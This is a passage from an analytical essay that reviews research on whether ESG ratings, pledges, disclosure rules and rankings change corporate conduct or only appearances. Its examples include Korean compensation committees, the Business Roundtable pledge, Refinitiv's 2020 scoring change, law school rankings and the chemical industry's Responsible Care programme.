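With so many indicators, it's hard to say what conduct each one should have changed. A compensation committee is easier to check because it has a definite job. It is a small group of directors that oversees executives' pay and is supposed to tie it to results. Listed companies in South Korea can choose whether to have one, and setting one up costs little because the directors are already on the board.

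Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Do ESG Governance Ratings Reward Form over Substance?*, followed 769 non-financial companies on the main Korean stock market from 2015 to 2024. The share with a compensation committee rose from 5.5 percent to about 21 percent. Most of the ratings come from KCGS, a Korean institute that grades companies from D to A+. The researchers converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 6.

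Companies with a committee scored 0.80 points higher on governance the following year, most of a letter grade, after adjusting for their previous score, size, profits, ownership, and any characteristics of the company that didn't change over time. The estimate is precise. Over the same period, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the average pay of executive directors or in how closely it followed profits. The highest-paid director's pay didn't change significantly either, whether or not that person belonged to the controlling family.

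The rise in the governance score is convincing, but the committee may not explain all of it. In the same regressions, environmental scores rose by 0.51 points and social scores by 0.29, and it's hard to see how a pay committee would cut pollution. Companies may have set up the committee alongside other new policies and committees in a wider effort to improve their ratings. The researchers tried to address this by using the adoption rate in a company's industry to predict whether the company had a committee. The environmental and social effects were then no longer significant, while the governance effect stayed at 0.77. But pressure on a whole industry could prompt several governance reforms at once, so this method doesn't isolate the committee's effect. When the researchers instead matched each adopter with a similar company that had no committee, the environmental effect reappeared, at 0.40.

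The evidence that pay stayed the same is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Without a committee, an extra percentage point of return on assets is associated with about 0.39 percent more pay. A committee is estimated to add another 0.34 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 1.23, so the committee could have eliminated the link between pay and profits or made it four times as strong. Two other results hint that pay changed, though both are only marginally significant. In one test, the estimate implies that bonuses for senior executives nearly tripled, and in the matched comparison average pay fell modestly. Committees were clearly associated with higher ratings, but we can't yet say with confidence that they had no effect on pay.

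For the 133 companies with LSEG governance scores, a committee was associated with a rise of 2.7 points out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relative to the usual spread of scores, the KCGS rise is more than five times as large. Kim and colleagues suggest that KCGS may understand Korean boards better and so notice a reform that LSEG misses, or that it may be giving credit for form. They favour the second explanation, arguing that a substantive improvement would probably have raised both scores. But a global rater like LSEG could easily overlook a substantive improvement. Companies can still learn from the difference that the same committee is worth far more points with one rater than with another.

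### Signing a pledge

A pledge can take even less effort, because it needs only a signature. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that companies should serve their workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as their shareholders. Chief executives of 181 companies signed it. The statement set no targets or deadlines, and Rajgopal, an accounting professor who studied the signatories, told Columbia Business School that there was no way to hold anyone to it.

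*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) considers whether the pledge could have been sincere, either because the signatories already treated people well or because they meant to start. Of the original 181 companies, 141 were publicly traded and had the necessary data. The researchers compared these with 3,961 other companies, weighted to match the signatories as a group on market value, profitability, debt and other financial measures. They measured conduct with Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 for breaking US federal laws.

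In 2018 and 2020, the signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than their weighted peers to have had any violation in a given year, with gaps of 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. They did not improve relative to their peers after signing, even in a comparison of 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021. Their carbon emissions were no better than their peers' and sometimes worse.

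Penalties depend on enforcement as well as conduct. Inspectors are likely to find more violations at a company with more factories, and matching companies on market value doesn't fully correct for that, although Raghunandan and Rajgopal say that their results hold if they match on the number of employees instead. This matters less when comparing companies before and after signing, since a company's exposure to inspectors usually changes slowly. Still, two years, one of them the first year of the pandemic, may be too short for a sincere company to show results.

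Despite these records, MSCI and Refinitiv both gave the signatories higher ESG scores than their peers. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) had already found a likely reason in a study of ESG funds, where companies' scores correlated with how much information they volunteered but not with their violations or emissions. Signing itself may not have raised the signatories' scores, since they may have been publishing more for years.

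Dammann and Lawrence (2024) report a more favorable result for the signatories. Signing predicted further improvement in ESG scores that were already high, especially on treatment of employees and communities. This result and the less favorable one could both be true. If scores mostly reflect disclosure, a company that signs the pledge and then publishes more about its staff will get a better score even if its violations stay the same. The higher scores are evidence of better conduct only if the scores measure conduct, which is the point in dispute.

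### Calculating the gap from the rater's own data

Violation records cover only detected lawbreaking. Some researchers have instead tried to measure the gap between policy and practice directly, using the data that raters collect. *ESG Policy–Practice Decoupling* (2025), a study from HEC Montréal, does this with ASSET4, the database behind the scores that Refinitiv and later LSEG sold. It reports that over 80 percent of companies show a misalignment, but this figure is easy to misread.

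The researchers began with 633 data items and removed the total scores, the measures of results, the controversies and anything specific to one industry. They sorted most of what was left into external actions, through which a company tells outsiders something, and internal actions, through which it changes how it operates. Words like "report", "claim" and "disclose" marked an item as external, while "initiatives", "practices" and "tools" marked it as internal. For environmental matters, this left 22 external and 19 internal items, each worth 1 or 0. The gap for a company is

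G = 10 × (E/22 − I/19)

where E and I are the numbers of external and internal actions the company has taken. A company with 11 external and 5 internal actions gets 5.0 − 2.6 = 2.4. A positive number means that its communication runs ahead of its internal work, which the researchers call greenwashing. A negative number means the reverse, and they call that brownwashing. The social index works the same way, with 19 external and 31 internal items.

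They calculated both indexes for 1,323 listed American companies, large and small, from 2016 to 2022. The figure of over 80 percent comes from the social index and counts gaps in both directions. Most of the companies had done more internally than they had communicated, so quoting the figure as the share of companies that don't practise what they preach reverses the main finding. On the environmental index, about 75 percent had a negative gap and only about 12 percent a positive one.

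The arithmetic is also a problem, because the researchers count a company as aligned only if its gap is exactly zero. Since 19 and 31 have no common factor, a company's share of the 19 external actions can equal its share of the 31 internal ones only if it has taken none of the actions or all of them. A company that has taken 10 of the external actions and 16 of the internal ones has done 53 percent of one list and 52 percent of the other, but the index still counts it as misaligned. The same restriction applies to 22 and 19, which also have no common factor. The 80 percent therefore shows little more than that ASSET4 had recorded at least one action for most companies.

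The size of the gap is more informative than the share of companies with one, but it depends on how hard the items are. If the internal list contains easier questions, most companies will have a negative gap even if their communication matches their work. If ASSET4's analysts, like LSEG's today, see only what companies make public, the index will also miss work that companies don't disclose.

The researchers removed measures of results from the index at the start, so at Merrow it could count a new statement about water or a new water-saving programme, but not the three litres of water used per litre of drink.

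## Tailoring disclosures and hiring rating consultants

Raters mostly work from what companies publish, so a company can also raise its score by changing its disclosures, and may not need a new policy. It can describe existing work in the terms analysts look for, or leave out a figure that looks bad.

### One rating cycle

Merrow's rating stood at 38 after it published its water policy. Suppose the rater now sends Merrow a draft of next year's profile and gives it three weeks to comment. The draft lists each indicator, Merrow's score on it and the document the analyst relied on. *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*, an article from the Australian news site The Fifth Estate, notes that some raters let companies review their profiles before release and that some send questionnaires. Refinitiv used only public documents, while S&P Global, another large rater, also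 surveys companies.

Merrow's sustainability manager starts with a gap analysis, a spreadsheet that lists each indicator beside what Merrow has published and the points it is missing. She finds 32 missing points for water drawn per litre of drink, which she can't get without new machines, and 30 for monthly reviews of metered water use. She phones the plants and learns that managers at two of the five already go through their meter readings every month, though nobody had ever written this down.

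She drafts a sentence for the company's website: "Monthly review of metered water use is part of plant management at Merrow." The lawyer approves it because it doesn't say how many plants do the review. The communications team publishes it, and she sends the rater a link. The analyst changes the 0 to 100, and Merrow's rating rises from 38 to 68. Persuading the other three plants to start reviewing their meters would have earned the same 30 points and might have uncovered a leak.

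A company can gain from this process without writing anything misleading. Suppose a rater scores a company on 100 equally weighted yes-or-no indicators and gets ten wrong, five in each direction, so the draft total is correct. The company points out the five errors that lowered its score and has no reason to mention the other five, so its final score is five points too high. If a smaller rival has the same ten errors but nobody to read the draft, its total stays correct. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2023) conclude that companies influence their ratings when they take part in the rating process, and selective corrections are one innocent way this could happen.

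### Who answers the raters

Slager and Gond (2022), in *The politics of reactivity*, report on 63 interviews with 75 managers who deal with raters on behalf of 60 multinational companies. Most had titles such as sustainability officer or director of corporate social responsibility, though some worked in investor relations. More than half reported directly to a board or sat on a board committee.

Responding to raters takes a lot of time. A manager at a European energy company said the company would spend two months responding to a single rater. Another company kept its employment data in separate systems across 55 countries. When raters asked for global figures that it considered irrelevant, it sent only its home-country figures. The manager there described this as a sensible limit on effort, while Slager and Gond class it as gaming. An outsider could reasonably accept either view, but a rater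 that took the home-country figures as typical of the whole company could be badly wrong.

For some of these managers, keeping a favourable ranking was an explicit performance objective, so their employers were rewarding them directly for the score, however they achieved it.

### When silence stopped earning half marks

Until April 2020, if a company published nothing on a yes-or-no item, such as whether it had a water efficiency policy, Refinitiv gave it half the maximum score for that item. Assuming an admitted "no" scored 0, a company without such a policy scored higher by saying nothing than by disclosing that it had none.

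Refinitiv then cut the score for a missing answer to 0. A company no longer gained anything by hiding a no, but it gained nothing by admitting one either. For a company that had been silent, the reward for being able to publish a yes doubled, from half the marks to all of them. (These are the marks before Refinitiv compared a company with its peers.)

Refinitiv also recalculated its old scores, so Kiesel and Schnitzler could download the score for the same company and year in February 2020 and again in September, and treat the difference as the effect of the new method. They did this for 6,149 companies worldwide. Scores fell for 86 percent of them, and the average change across the whole sample was a drop of 7.8 points out of 100. Most losses were 25 points or less, and some companies gained up to 10 points. Refinitiv changed its industry weights and its treatment of controversies at the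 same time, but neither change would have lowered the scores of so many companies.

For each extra 7.5 points a company lost in the revision, it later gained about 2 points relative to the others. That gain is small on a 100-point scale, but companies' scores changed by only 2.3 points on average. The recovery came mainly from companies whose scores had fallen. Their scores from S&P Global improved too, although S&P had not changed its method.

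Much of the recovery came from disclosure and new structures. Among companies that lost more than 10 points, the share with a sustainability report rose from about 40 percent to over 80 percent within two years. The share with a sustainability committee rose to 60 percent by 2022, from a starting point that Kiesel and Schnitzler give as 30 percent in one place and just under 40 percent in another.

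They found no matching rise in signatures to the United Nations Global Compact, a set of non-binding principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, even though signing is easy. The increases came where companies had the most points to gain. Publishing a sustainability report was associated with a Refinitiv score nearly 10 points higher, and having a committee with a score about 7 points higher, compared with fewer than 4 points for signing the Compact.

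The companies that lost more points also became more likely to answer S&P Global's survey, although the response rate rose in every group. Companies that answered scored nearly 10 points higher with S&P and 3.6 points higher with Refinitiv. Refinitiv never saw their answers, so the smaller gain must have come from something else these companies were doing. The rest of the S&P gain probably came from the answers, though the two raters' points aren't strictly comparable.

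### Companies that were already catching up

It's tempting to conclude that Refinitiv took away the half marks and companies wrote reports to win them back. The trouble is that Refinitiv's change didn't hit companies at random. It hit the ones that published least, and these were already far behind in 2018:

| | Companies that lost more than 10 points | Companies that gained points |
|---|---|---|
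| Published a sustainability report | just over 40% | over 80% |
| Had a sustainability committee | 30% | over 70% |
| Yes-or-no items recorded as yes | 25% | 50% |
| Environmental items recorded as yes | under 15% | 35% |

Companies everywhere were publishing more reports in these years. The group already above 80 percent could rise by at most 20 percentage points, while the other could rise by nearly 60, so the gap would probably have narrowed even if Refinitiv had kept its old method.

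The timing supports the same conclusion. Kiesel and Schnitzler estimated the catch-up separately for each year and found that it had already begun in the scores for 2019, which were based on documents from before the change. Sustainability reports also show the early start, and the trend in scores didn't get steeper in 2020. Companies couldn't have been responding to a change that hadn't happened yet, so at least part of the improvement has another cause. Refinitiv may have been responding to the same investor pressure that was already pushing companies to report.

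Some of the evidence supports Refinitiv's influence more strongly. In S&P Global's scores, the catch-up is close to zero in 2019 and appears only from 2020. For committees and survey responses, the earlier trend is visible but not statistically significant. Refinitiv's change may well have led some companies to act sooner, but any other pressure on poor reporters that began in 2020 would have produced the same pattern. Kiesel and Schnitzler say they can't separate the two, and they don't claim a causal effect.

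In their data, the companies whose scores rose under the new method were, on average, heavier carbon emitters. In 2018 these companies' direct emissions relative to revenue were about two-thirds higher than those of the other companies. Oil companies and other heavy emitters have faced questions about carbon for years, so they may have had more reports for Refinitiv's analysts to read.

These companies also cut their emissions per dollar of revenue the most, though in 2022 they still emitted more per dollar than the others had in 2018. The companies that had lost points and started publishing reports showed no comparable fall, but they may have needed more time. Part of the heavy emitters' improvement may only reflect oil and gas prices, which were higher in 2022 than in 2018, because higher prices lower emissions per dollar. The study found no significant link between the revisions and total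 direct emissions.

### Publishing the flattering part

A company that writes its first sustainability report has to choose what to include. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable information and leaving out unfavourable information, even if every figure in the report is accurate.

One way to measure selective disclosure is to compare the share of relevant items that a company publishes with the share of its environmental damage that those items cover. Suppose ten items are relevant to a drinks company called Merrow. It publishes eight, including office paper, business travel and delivery vans, but omits river water and the energy used to wash bottles. If the published items cover only 15 percent of Merrow's environmental damage, the two shares are 80 percent and 15 percent. A rater that gives one point per item would rate Merrow as very open.

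Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016) examined which companies disclose most selectively, using 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007, when many large companies were starting to report on the environment. In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel set out two opposing predictions. Under the usual theory of voluntary disclosure, companies publish what helps their reputation, so the dirtiest companies should be the most selective because they have the most to hide. But dirty companies also attract more attention from campaigners and journalists, and the fear of being caught hiding bad figures gives them a reason to publish those figures themselves.

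The evidence supported the second prediction more strongly. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international expectations of openness. Marquis and Toffel reasoned that campaigners need organizations to work through and legal protection when they speak, so they looked at the number of environmental groups in a company's home country and at that country's civil liberties and political rights. They also expected companies to learn new standards of openness by doing business abroad.

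Scrutiny is a reasonable explanation for these results, but the countries differ in other ways. A country with many environmental groups and a free press may also have laws that force polluters to publish their largest emissions. A polluter there would look less selective even without scrutiny from campaigners. The data also end in 2007, well before Refinitiv stopped giving half marks for undisclosed items, so they can't show how companies choose what to publish when a rater gives points for each item disclosed.

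Attention doesn't guarantee candour either. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto destroyed a 46,000-year-old sacred site at Juukan Gorge in Australia to get at iron ore. As The Fifth Estate recounts, Rio Tinto's report for 2019 had described its dealings with communities as respectful of their dignity, rights and culture, and S&P had judged its treatment of local communities to be at least in line with industry standards. The Fifth Estate uses the case to question ratings in general. One disaster can't show how often raters miss such problems, but it is a reason to be careful about relying on a company's description of itself.

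If scrutiny reduces selective disclosure, the same questionnaire may not suit every country. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), an article about their study, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou suggest that disclosure programmes tailor their requirements to where companies are based. For example, a programme could insist on specific figures in countries with few campaigners to notice a gap. That would save effort elsewhere, though companies in the stricter group would surely complain.

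### What managers say they do

Company data show what changed after a rating but not why. For managers' reasons, researchers have had to ask them.

Clementino and Perkins (2020), in *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, interviewed companies operating in Italy. Kiesel and Schnitzler count 18 companies, and The Fifth Estate says that most were utilities. Clementino and Perkins sorted the responses into four types of conformity or resistance. Some companies conformed actively, adopting new policies because of their ratings, while others conformed passively, grudgingly meeting some of the requirements or seeking a compromise with their own objectives. Companies that resisted could be hostile or dismissive, or could try to influence the rating process.

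The most common response was to publish more information on the rated topics, in a format that suited the raters. Fewer companies changed their policies, practices or results. Managers' choices depended on whether they believed a good score would bring material benefits and whether the raters' demands fitted the company's strategy. Clementino and Perkins conclude that ratings don't push all companies in the same direction, and they question whether ratings improve conduct. Their study of eighteen companies in one country can't settle that question, but Kiesel and Schnitzler found much the same in thousands of companies, where disclosure grew faster than any visible change in emissions.

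Slager and Gond found four responses. The most common was grumbling, which was often just talk. But one manager who grumbled was considering no longer answering the most demanding raters, and the company later announced that it would not take part in certain ratings. One manager said that when a few people in his line of work met in a pub, they would end up in a "joint rant" about ratings. Managers complained about the workload and doubted that investors used the results. The workload complaints are understandable, since Slager and Gond cite an estimate of more than 600 separate ratings of corporate responsibility worldwide.

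Some managers went further and contested the scores. They objected to analysts' reliance on old news stories, or said that a conglomerate didn't fit the industry template the rater had used. A defence company threatened legal action a few times over statements it considered untrue, and the rater tended to get scared and remove them. Raters make mistakes, so some of these objections must be right. But a threat also works against an accurate statement if the rater can't afford a lawsuit, and a reader of the final profile wouldn't know that anything had been removed.

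Managers also cherry-picked raters, choosing which to answer according to the rater's standing, its clients and how well they expected to score. They could then publicize only the best results. A company that does badly with three raters and well with a fourth can, without lying, include only the fourth rating in its annual report.

The fourth response was to use ratings to win arguments inside the company. Slager and Gond call this microstatactivism, from a French term for activism that uses statistics. A sustainability manager who has asked for money for years may get it when a competitor scores higher. A good score can also help by showing the board that earlier spending worked. One company narrowly missed a place in a Dow Jones sustainability index, and its owners took this very personally. The manager recalled being told to use "whatever resources you need" to get back in.

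This is probably the best argument for ratings in the interviews, because it gives people who want real improvement power they wouldn't otherwise have. But the same manager was told to use whatever name was needed "to get the information", so at least some of the new power went into collecting data for the rater. Merrow's sustainability manager could use a bad score to demand new bottle-washing machines, or to demand that the plants return her forms on time. The interviews don't show which kind of request managers usually make.

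Most managers gave more than one response. Grumbling and cherry-picking appeared together in 45 percent of cases, a combination that Slager and Gond call cynical. Contesting scores while using them for internal change, which they call pragmatic, also appeared in 45 percent, and the two groups can overlap. The pragmatic combination was more common at companies with good records and at companies that different raters scored differently. That makes sense, since managers can cite a good score in a budget meeting and use a higher score from one rater to dispute a lower score from another.

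Slager and Gond didn't try to interview a representative sample. Their companies were large, mostly European and already rated, and none had an especially poor record. Managers could complain about raters without embarrassment, and several suspected other companies of gaming the ratings. But few people would risk their reputations by volunteering that they had done so themselves, so the interviews may understate gaming.

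### What consultants sell

A company that finds this too much work can hire consultants to gather the data, organize it by the standards that raters and regulators recognize, and write a report the public can follow. For Merrow, a consultant might do the gap analysis, draft the missing documents and answer the questionnaires. Some raters also sell advice to companies.

An article in The Conversation, whose lead author used to work in sustainability reporting in Indonesia, describes the limits on these consultants. The client hires them to finish a report by a deadline and decides which employees they may talk to. Some of their information comes from simplified forms that employees fill in quickly. Management then reads the draft closely and has the final say on what goes in. A reader may take the consultant's involvement as a sign of independence, but the consultant cannot restore the river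 water to Merrow's report if Merrow takes it out.

These are one practitioner's observations and some general argument, so they don't show how common the practice is. Basic figures on the consulting business are also hard to find. An article in The Conversation reports that consulting firms have quickly expanded their services for sustainability reports. It also reports that 98 percent of top Australian companies published one in the previous year, when reporting was still voluntary in Australia, but doesn't give the number that paid for help.

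*Rate the Raters* (2025), a report by the consultancy ERM, draws on survey answers from 386 corporate sustainability professionals in 39 countries. According to ERM, 84 percent of companies plan to keep engaging with ratings. The survey's results deserve some caution because ERM sells sustainability advice, so a high figure suits its business, and because people who answer a survey about ratings are probably more interested in them than people who don't.

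Other answers are less convenient for ERM and so perhaps more believable. Forty-six percent of the companies expect ratings to become less relevant. Most actively engage with three to five raters, and the share responding to more than ten has fallen by over half since 2023. ERM says this is because sustainability teams are overworked and have to choose. Slager and Gond would call some of this cherry-picking. A company that drops the raters with the longest questionnaires may also be dropping the ones that ask the hardest questions.

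The share of companies naming investors as their main reason for engaging fell from 57 to 46 percent in two years, while the share naming customers rose from 7 to 23 percent. A supermarket chain, for example, could ask Merrow for a rating before signing a contract. Losing that contract would probably cost Merrow far more than a slightly higher interest rate or a consultant's fee.

ERM's headline findings don't include what companies spend on consultants or how many hire them. The best clue to cost is still the energy company that spends two months a year on one rater. ERM has more than 8,000 staff in 40 countries, so there is clearly a lot of money in sustainability consulting. But its staff also do technical work, so its headcount is a poor guide to the market for help with ratings.

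That technical work is the best reason to think consultants can do some good. Merrow's sustainability manager knows one drinks company, while a consultant may have seen thirty bottling plants. The consultant might know that a plant can reuse water from the final rinse in the first. While filling in a questionnaire, she might also notice that the water bill doesn't match the meter, and find the bypass pipe that nobody at head office knew about. A company that only wanted a better score would then have paid for a real improvement.

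It isn't known whether this happens often. Kiesel and Schnitzler don't separate companies that hired consultants from those that wrote their own reports. To isolate the effect of consultants, researchers would need to compare the two groups on a measure such as metered water use and account for why companies hire consultants. A company might hire them because it has already decided to improve, or because it has just had a scandal.

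What a consultant does also depends a lot on what the client asks for. If Merrow pays its consultant to save water, she will want to visit the plants. But if it pays her to raise the rating by June, and gives her only a form and one contact at head office, she will probably present the data more clearly but repeat the wrong meter reading.

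## When adopted policies change practice

Most of the companies discussed so far kept their formal policies separate from their actual practices. American law schools tried to do the same in response to a magazine ranking but mostly failed, which makes them the strongest counterexample to the decoupling account.

### Law schools that could not shield their work

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed well over a hundred administrators and professors about the rankings, and reported in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) that schools had changed how they admitted students, awarded scholarships and spent their budgets. Reactivity means that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, the schools should have published something flattering and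 left everyone to work as before.

One reason is that a school had to change the numbers behind its score to raise it, and could not simply write a document. At the time, about 40 percent of the score came from the school's reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25 percent from how selective it was, 20 percent from graduates' jobs and bar exam results, and 15 percent from resources such as spending per student.

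It could do so without teaching anyone more law. Take an invented school with 201 full-time first-year students, 91 of whom scored at least 165 on the admission test. U.S. News used the median score, which here belongs to the 101st student and is below 165. If the school moves 20 of the lower scorers into a part-time programme, 181 full-time students remain, the middle one is the 91st, and the median reaches 165. Some schools did this, because for years U.S. News counted only full-time students. (It later began counting both.)

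Using a median made an applicant just above the target score worth much more to a school than one just below it. Schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Careers staff spent hours tracing graduates to find out whether they had jobs, which left less time to help current students find work.

In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland explain why law school deans couldn't leave the ranking to the press office. They draw on Michel Foucault's work on how constant observation changes the people being observed. An accreditation team visits only every few years, but applicants, alumni, trustees and employers can look up a school's rank at any time, so a dean can't satisfy one audience while keeping the others away. The ranking also put every school on the same scale. A school that admitted students with low test scores in order to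 train lawyers for a poor city was now measured against Yale and looked worse.

People inside the schools came to use the ranking themselves. Professors who thought it was nonsense still felt proud when their school rose and embarrassed when it fell. Administrators began to ask how ordinary decisions would affect the rank. Sociologists call the result tight coupling, meaning that an outside demand affects daily work almost directly.

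The interviews are good evidence that the work changed, but they can't show how much of the change the ranking caused. American colleges in general were giving more scholarships for test scores in these years, and a dean who has cut aid to poor students has a reason to blame the ranking. The changes also improved schools' rankings more than they improved legal education, because paying to attract students with high scores doesn't make the teaching better.

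Companies with ESG ratings have more freedom in how they respond, because many raters score them and the raters disagree. In an earlier article, *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argued that business schools felt less pressure than law schools because several publications ranked them, so a dean who did badly in one ranking could point to another. The cherry-picking that Slager and Gond's managers described also depends on having several raters who disagree.

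Even top-ranked schools find it difficult to leave a dominant ranking. In November 2022, the Yale and Harvard law schools announced that they would stop supplying data to U.S. News. The protest had some effect, since U.S. News dropped spending per student from its formula and gave reputation surveys less weight. But U.S. News has continued to rank both schools using public data.

### A good rating that companies seemed not to want

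A rating can also change conduct in the wrong direction. In the early 1990s KLD Research & Analytics, one of the first firms to rate companies' social conduct, began labeling large American companies generous if they gave at least 1.5 percent of their pre-tax profits to charity. One of its founders hoped that companies without the label would give more.

In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, management researchers Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos summarize their study of how companies responded to KLD's ratings. Companies that KLD rated generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of just over 2 percent of profits to about 1.5 percent. Those below the threshold for that rating appeared not to respond at all.

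Lewis and Carlos suspect that the companies wanted to avoid the label, rather than that they relaxed once they had a good score. Most American investors at the time thought that a company's job was to maximize returns to its shareholders, and an award for generosity suggested that managers were giving those returns away. Managers may also have disliked the extra attention. Analysts and institutional investors penalized companies with favourable ratings, but they reacted more slowly than the companies did, so Lewis and Carlos think many managers saw the penalty coming.

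The average fell almost exactly to KLD's threshold of 1.5 percent, which fits either motive. A company that wanted to keep the label as cheaply as possible would stop just above the threshold, and one that wanted to lose it would stop just below. Telling the two motives apart would require figures for individual companies.

Two simpler explanations look weaker. Unusually generous companies might have drifted back toward the average anyway, but the gap between the two groups had lasted many years before KLD started. Rising profits would lower giving as a share of profits even if no company cut its donations, but that should also have happened at the less generous companies.

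The KLD case is over thirty years old, and investors might welcome a label for generosity more today. But the lesson Lewis and Carlos draw from it still applies. When people disagree about whether a kind of conduct is good, publicity for it can discourage the companies already doing it. Some companies that do more than they report, a practice the HEC Montréal researchers called brownwashing, may also be avoiding attention.

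### New staff who believe in the policy

KLD's label worked quickly but poorly. A policy that a company adopted for show can also gradually change what the company does over several years, even if no senior manager decides that it should.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a budgeting policy meant to replace officials' discretion with technical rules. Its leaders, who had made their careers under the old system, went on dividing the money much as before. But they needed to hire people with the right training to make the policy look real, and the new staff believed in it. As more of them arrived and some rose to senior posts, the agency began to follow the rules it had adopted for appearance's sake.

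A policy adopted for appearances can change practice only if keeping up the appearance requires hiring skilled people and those people gain some power. Merrow needs no one to maintain its two-page water policy, but a promise to publish audited water figures for each plant might oblige it to hire an engineer who cares about the figures.

One agency can't show how common this is, but there is broader evidence that making somebody responsible for a policy matters. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity measures led to more women and Black people in management. Training and performance reviews had little effect. Giving a manager or a committee responsibility for diversity did more, and made some of the other measures work better.

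Employers that create such a post may already have been more serious than others. Comparing each workplace with its own past removes constant differences between employers, but an employer could have become more serious in the year it created the post. Even so, some of the offices that Edelman treated as visible signs of compliance probably did some good.

### Talk that creates obligations

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), argue that a company can improve its conduct by announcing corporate social responsibility (CSR) ideals it doesn't yet meet. Employees can quote the announcement when they ask for money, and outsiders can ask what has happened since. Managers who keep repeating it may come to believe it. If critics allowed companies to talk only about what they had already achieved, this pressure would disappear.

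The argument is theoretical, and Brunsson's opposite claim, that talk can replace action, better fits the unused incentive plans. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger probably depends on whether anyone later checks that companies did what they said.

Hardly anyone checks whether companies meet their emissions targets. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. About 9 percent had missed their targets, and another 31 percent had stopped reporting on them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. The press covered only three of the failures. Share prices and environmental scores didn't change noticeably after a missed target, although companies had received better press coverage and higher scores for announcing their targets.

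The other 60 percent or so reached their targets, which is more than a skeptic would expect. Some of the targets must have been easy, and the pandemic closed many factories in 2020. The study can't show how many of these companies would have cut their emissions anyway, but it shows that companies face few consequences for breaking this sort of promise.

In 2003 ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied how people inside and outside the banks talked about the standard in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012). A bank might sign to protect its reputation, but it then has to describe itself as a responsible lender. Campaigners, who have repeatedly criticized banks that fund such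 projects, can quote that description when they object to a loan, and the bank finds it awkward to reply that it didn't mean it. So it makes a small concession, such as hiring a specialist or consulting a community, which makes the next request harder to refuse.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows the limits of the principles' influence. Many of the banks that financed it had signed the principles. After the Standing Rock Sioux and their supporters protested in 2016, several banks sold their shares of the loan, and the signatories later tightened the standard's rules on Indigenous peoples, but the pipeline still opened in 2017. Haack and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because what people say about a standard can't establish whether borrowers build dams any differently.

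### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, started Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join. Members pledged to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety, and reported their own progress to the association. The programme had no explicit penalties for companies that made no progress.

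Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the same federal inventory of toxic releases as Cornaggia and Cornaggia, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Once the programme was running, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly.

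A heavily polluting company has an obvious reason to join. All members share the programme's good reputation, but each pays for its own improvements, so a member that does nothing still gets most of the benefit. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. However, the programme lacked both penalties and independent inspection, and their study can't show which was the bigger problem.

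Later research supports them on pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. Perhaps members followed the codes that served their own interests, since an explosion wrecks the owner's equipment and makes the news, while a steady, legal release does neither.

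### Promises under inspection

Companies behave differently when inspectors are likely to visit. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly, fixes it and promises to prevent another. The company is in effect promising to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies kept these promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act.

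Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants were less likely to keep them if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance. The last result is discouraging because plants with poor records most need to change.

Inspections help but threats do not. Short and Toffel think this is because a threat can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A simpler possibility is that threats bring in plants that had no wish to police themselves, while the plants that volunteer are mostly willing. A rater that gives points for a policy could likewise lead companies to adopt it when they have no wish to follow it.

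In a follow-up, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected plants less once the companies had promised to inspect themselves. The plants had improved, so the lighter treatment was reasonable on average. But if plants kept their promises partly because of inspections, regulators can't cut inspections very far before plants start breaking those promises.

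### Investors and reporting laws

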